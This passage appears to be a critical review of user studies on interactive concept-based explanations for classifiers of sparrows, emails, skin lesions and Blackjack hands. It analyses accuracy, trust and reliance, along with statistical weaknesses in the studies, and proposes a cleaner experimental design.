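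Leaving out the people who never edited also raised the editable-concepts group's accuracy on the sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = .049). This is the main evidence that interaction helps, but it excludes people from only one of the two groups. The label-only group presumably also contained people who would never have clicked on anything, and there is no way to identify and remove them.

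Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that self-selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement for the emails. Their own estimates weaken this argument. When they excluded people who never edited, the odds ratio for a right answer, relative to the label-only group, rose from 1.39 to 1.89 for the sparrows and from 1.15 to 1.41 for the emails. The rise for the emails is smaller and the resulting advantage isn't significant, but it is in the same direction, as we would expect if the people who edit are simply more careful.

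They also attribute the improvement mainly to greater resistance to wrong labels, but correctly classified birds contributed more to it. Accuracy rose more on misclassified birds (from 60% to 65%) than on the others (from 89% to 91%). But four times as many birds were correctly classified, so they contributed 1.6 points to the overall improvement and the misclassified birds 1.0. The difference between people who edited and the label-only group was significant for right labels (p = .031) but not for wrong ones. Even the people who edited were no better on misclassified birds than people without AI, who got about 69% of them right.

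### Confidence and trust

People shown concepts reported guessing less often. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and in the sparrow study those without AI chose the lowest rating, a pure guess, for about one bird in ten, compared with about one in 27 for those with fixed concepts and about one in 18 for those with editable concepts. Yet people with fixed concepts were right about only half of the misclassified birds. Bogani and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong labels, so it is unclear how confident people were when they accepted a wrong one.

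Average ratings of trust in the classifier did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. However, participants who had edited concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice (median 3.5 versus 4 for the emails, and 4 versus 5 for the sparrows). Seeing the classifier's errors may have lowered their opinion of it, or people with a low opinion may have been more inclined to edit. The lower ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since the classifier was wrong about one item in five.

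### Wrong concepts beside right labels

A reader who finds a wrong concept in a report may reject a correct label. Bogani and colleagues looked for this in an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study. They counted the wrong entries in each report, using their hand annotations of the photographs, and checked whether people followed a correct label less often when the report had more wrong entries. They left out the emails because their own annotations of them were too inconsistent.

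With fixed concepts, each additional wrong entry multiplied the odds of following the right label by 0.72. If 92% of people followed a right label when every entry was correct, about 89% would follow it with one wrong entry and 86% with two. But the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.32 to 1.59), so one wrong entry could have lowered the 92% to 79% or raised it to 95%. With editable concepts, the estimated effect was slightly positive (an odds ratio of 1.12 in the paper's text and 1.21 in its results table), but also far from significant.

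Only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = .042). It is in some ways better evidence than either estimate alone, because both groups saw the same birds. Within one group, errors could look harmful even if nobody noticed them, since birds with misdetected features may be harder to judge. The difference suggests that wrong entries affect people less when they can correct them, perhaps because people who correct a concept and see the label stay the same learn that the error didn't matter.

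This analysis covers only the 16 photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, and none of their reports had more than two wrong entries. A full assessment would also have to include the misclassified birds, because a wrong entry is useful when it leads people to reject a wrong label.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw flawed explanations of correct decisions. Most tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision rather than immediately doubting the decision. This fits the sparrow estimates, in which all but a small minority would keep a correct label despite a wrong entry.

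The opposite danger is that a correct explanation leads people to trust a wrong label. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that good explanations based on examples can be deceptive, and cites a finding that experts were more easily misled by them when the AI was wrong. It also cites a study in which explanations based on features helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. Buçinca and colleagues found the reverse when they used ingredient lists as features and similar meals as examples, so the type of explanation probably doesn't determine by itself whether people rely on the AI when they should.

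### Skin specialists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. A concept bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts provided a second diagnosis, which was right for seven of the ten photographs. Everyone could edit the concepts with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

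The specialists were right 78.3% of the time, more often than the model. But every group worked with both the model and concepts, so the specialists might have done just as well alone.

Seven of the 12 specialists edited concepts, and two of them made almost 60 of the 93 edits. When the specialists edited nothing, they agreed with the model's label 81.8% of the time. When they edited something, they agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time, which is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy.

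A specialist can agree with a model as often as the model is right, but on the wrong cases. Suppose a model is right about seven photographs in ten and a specialist agrees with it on seven. If those are the seven the model got right, the specialist is right about all ten. If they are the three it got wrong and four it got right, the specialist is right about only four. In the study, accuracy hardly differed between specialists who edited (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

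The difference in agreement was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .03), which counts differences in one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .06. The published margins of error also match a calculation that treats all 120 diagnoses as independent, although 12 people made them and two people made most of the edits.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack in eight groups of 13. A model read the cards from an image, reported concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Half the groups used an accurate model. The others used one trained on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens, so it misread some ordinary cards. The most relevant comparison is between groups that saw only the recommended move and groups that also saw the concepts but could not edit them.

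| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts right, on test images | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Recommended moves right, on test images | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Players agreed with the model, no concepts | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Players agreed with the model, with concepts | 84.5% | 73.9% |
| Players chose the right move, no concepts | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Players chose the right move, with concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

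Agreement should be compared with the figures in the second row. Furby and colleagues at one point compare it with those in the first row, which are the accuracies of the concepts. The choice of row matters most for the inaccurate model, whose recommendations were wrong nearly one time in five.

With both models, players who saw concepts agreed with the model more often and chose more right moves. The gain in accuracy was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .042) but wouldn't have been in a two-tailed one. For the accurate model, more agreement almost inevitably leads to more right moves, since nearly every recommendation was right. For the inaccurate model, the published figures combine how often players followed right and wrong recommendations, and separate figures would be more informative.

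If the models did as well in the games as on the test images, players with the accurate model would have done best by always following it. Even when shown concepts, these players were about eight points less accurate than their model, while players with the inaccurate model were about as accurate as theirs. Players had some reason to hesitate to follow the model, since they may have had strategies of their own.

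However, the figures for the accurate model are not quite consistent. If the model was right on 98.9% of the moves and players on 91.0%, they must have agreed on at least 89.9%, but the measured agreement was 84.5%. Furby and colleagues averaged accuracy over participants and apparently averaged agreement over moves, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have been less accurate on the hands that people actually played.

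### Corrected concepts and worse labels

Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit concepts did so. With the inaccurate model and no saliency maps, players who edited chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have edited but didn't. With the accurate model, players who edited did worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. This would fit the idea that editing helps mainly when there are errors to correct, but the groups were very small, the players chose whether to edit, and the overall effect of editing wasn't significant.

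Koh and colleagues had shown that a model's labels improve when a program replaces its concept scores with the annotated values. Furby and colleagues checked whether this also happens when people make the changes. People's edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but only the inaccurate Blackjack model's labels improved. The skin model's labels mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the accurate Blackjack model's labels got worse.

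Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models give different weight to the same concepts, so people correct entries that matter little to the model. Only 14 of the specialists' 93 edits changed the label. Leakage could have a similar effect, since an accurate correction can erase other information that the model was using. The sliders may also have contributed, since about two-thirds of the players' edits were adjustments to intermediate values or repeated changes to the same concept, which look more like exploration than correction. If someone exploring leaves a slider in an arbitrary position, the final label is little evidence of the value of corrections.

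### Where the studies agree and conflict

In both sets of experiments, people who saw concepts were more accurate on average than people who saw only the label, but the difference was small and uncertain. Many people ignored the option to edit the concepts. Those who used it tended to do better when the classifier had made mistakes, but neither team assigned people to edit at random, so editing may not be why they did better.

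The skin specialists agreed with the model less often when they edited, while the card players agreed with it more often, 86.7% of the time compared with 77.1% when they didn't edit. Furby and colleagues suggest that the specialists used the model only as a second opinion, whereas unsure players followed it. But much of the apparent conflict comes from how agreement was counted for the card players. The 86.7% includes agreement with any label that appeared after an edit, so a player who had always meant to stand could move the sliders until the model recommended standing, and this would count as agreement. Players agreed with the *original* recommendation 76.7% of the time when they edited, about as often as when they didn't.

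The two teams also mean different things by trust. Furby and colleagues infer trust from people's agreement with the classifier and conclude that editing concepts often increases it. Bogani and colleagues asked people for ratings and found that one rating was lower among those who edited. Both findings could be true, because someone can have a lower opinion of a classifier overall and still follow it on a particular item after correcting its concepts.

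Studies in medicine don't yet resolve these questions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred them to heat maps. A study of seven radiologists reported that they scored prostate scans better with interactive concepts. But Buçinca and colleagues showed that judgments of usefulness and preference are poor substitutes for measuring appropriate reliance, and seven people are too few to measure it.

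A larger experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested the same 76 dermatologists using AI with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (p = .013, two-tailed). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This is stronger evidence of an overall benefit than either concept study, but the average doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong labels or accepted more right ones.

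### Isolating the effect of a wrong concept

Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the concepts. In the sparrow study, the number of wrong entries depended on the photograph, so reports with more errors also showed different birds. In the Blackjack study, the inaccurate model both misread more cards and recommended more wrong moves, and players may have trusted it less for either reason.

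A cleaner experiment would show different people the same photograph with the same label, and randomly vary whether one entry in the report is right or wrong. It would include both right and wrong labels. The altered reports would still be believable, because classifiers that use graded scores can give different labels for identical lists. Any difference in how often people followed the label would be due to the wrong entry.

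The experiment's result would have to be combined with the classifier's real error rates. According to the species annotations, at most about 31% of the sparrow classifier's reports with a wrong entry also have a wrong label. If a wrong entry made people ten percentage points less likely to follow any label, right or wrong, their accuracy on these reports would fall by at least 3.8 percentage points. People could still benefit from wrong entries if these made them reject wrong labels much more often than right ones. For this classifier, the experiment would have to show a drop in following wrong labels more than twice as large as the drop for right ones.
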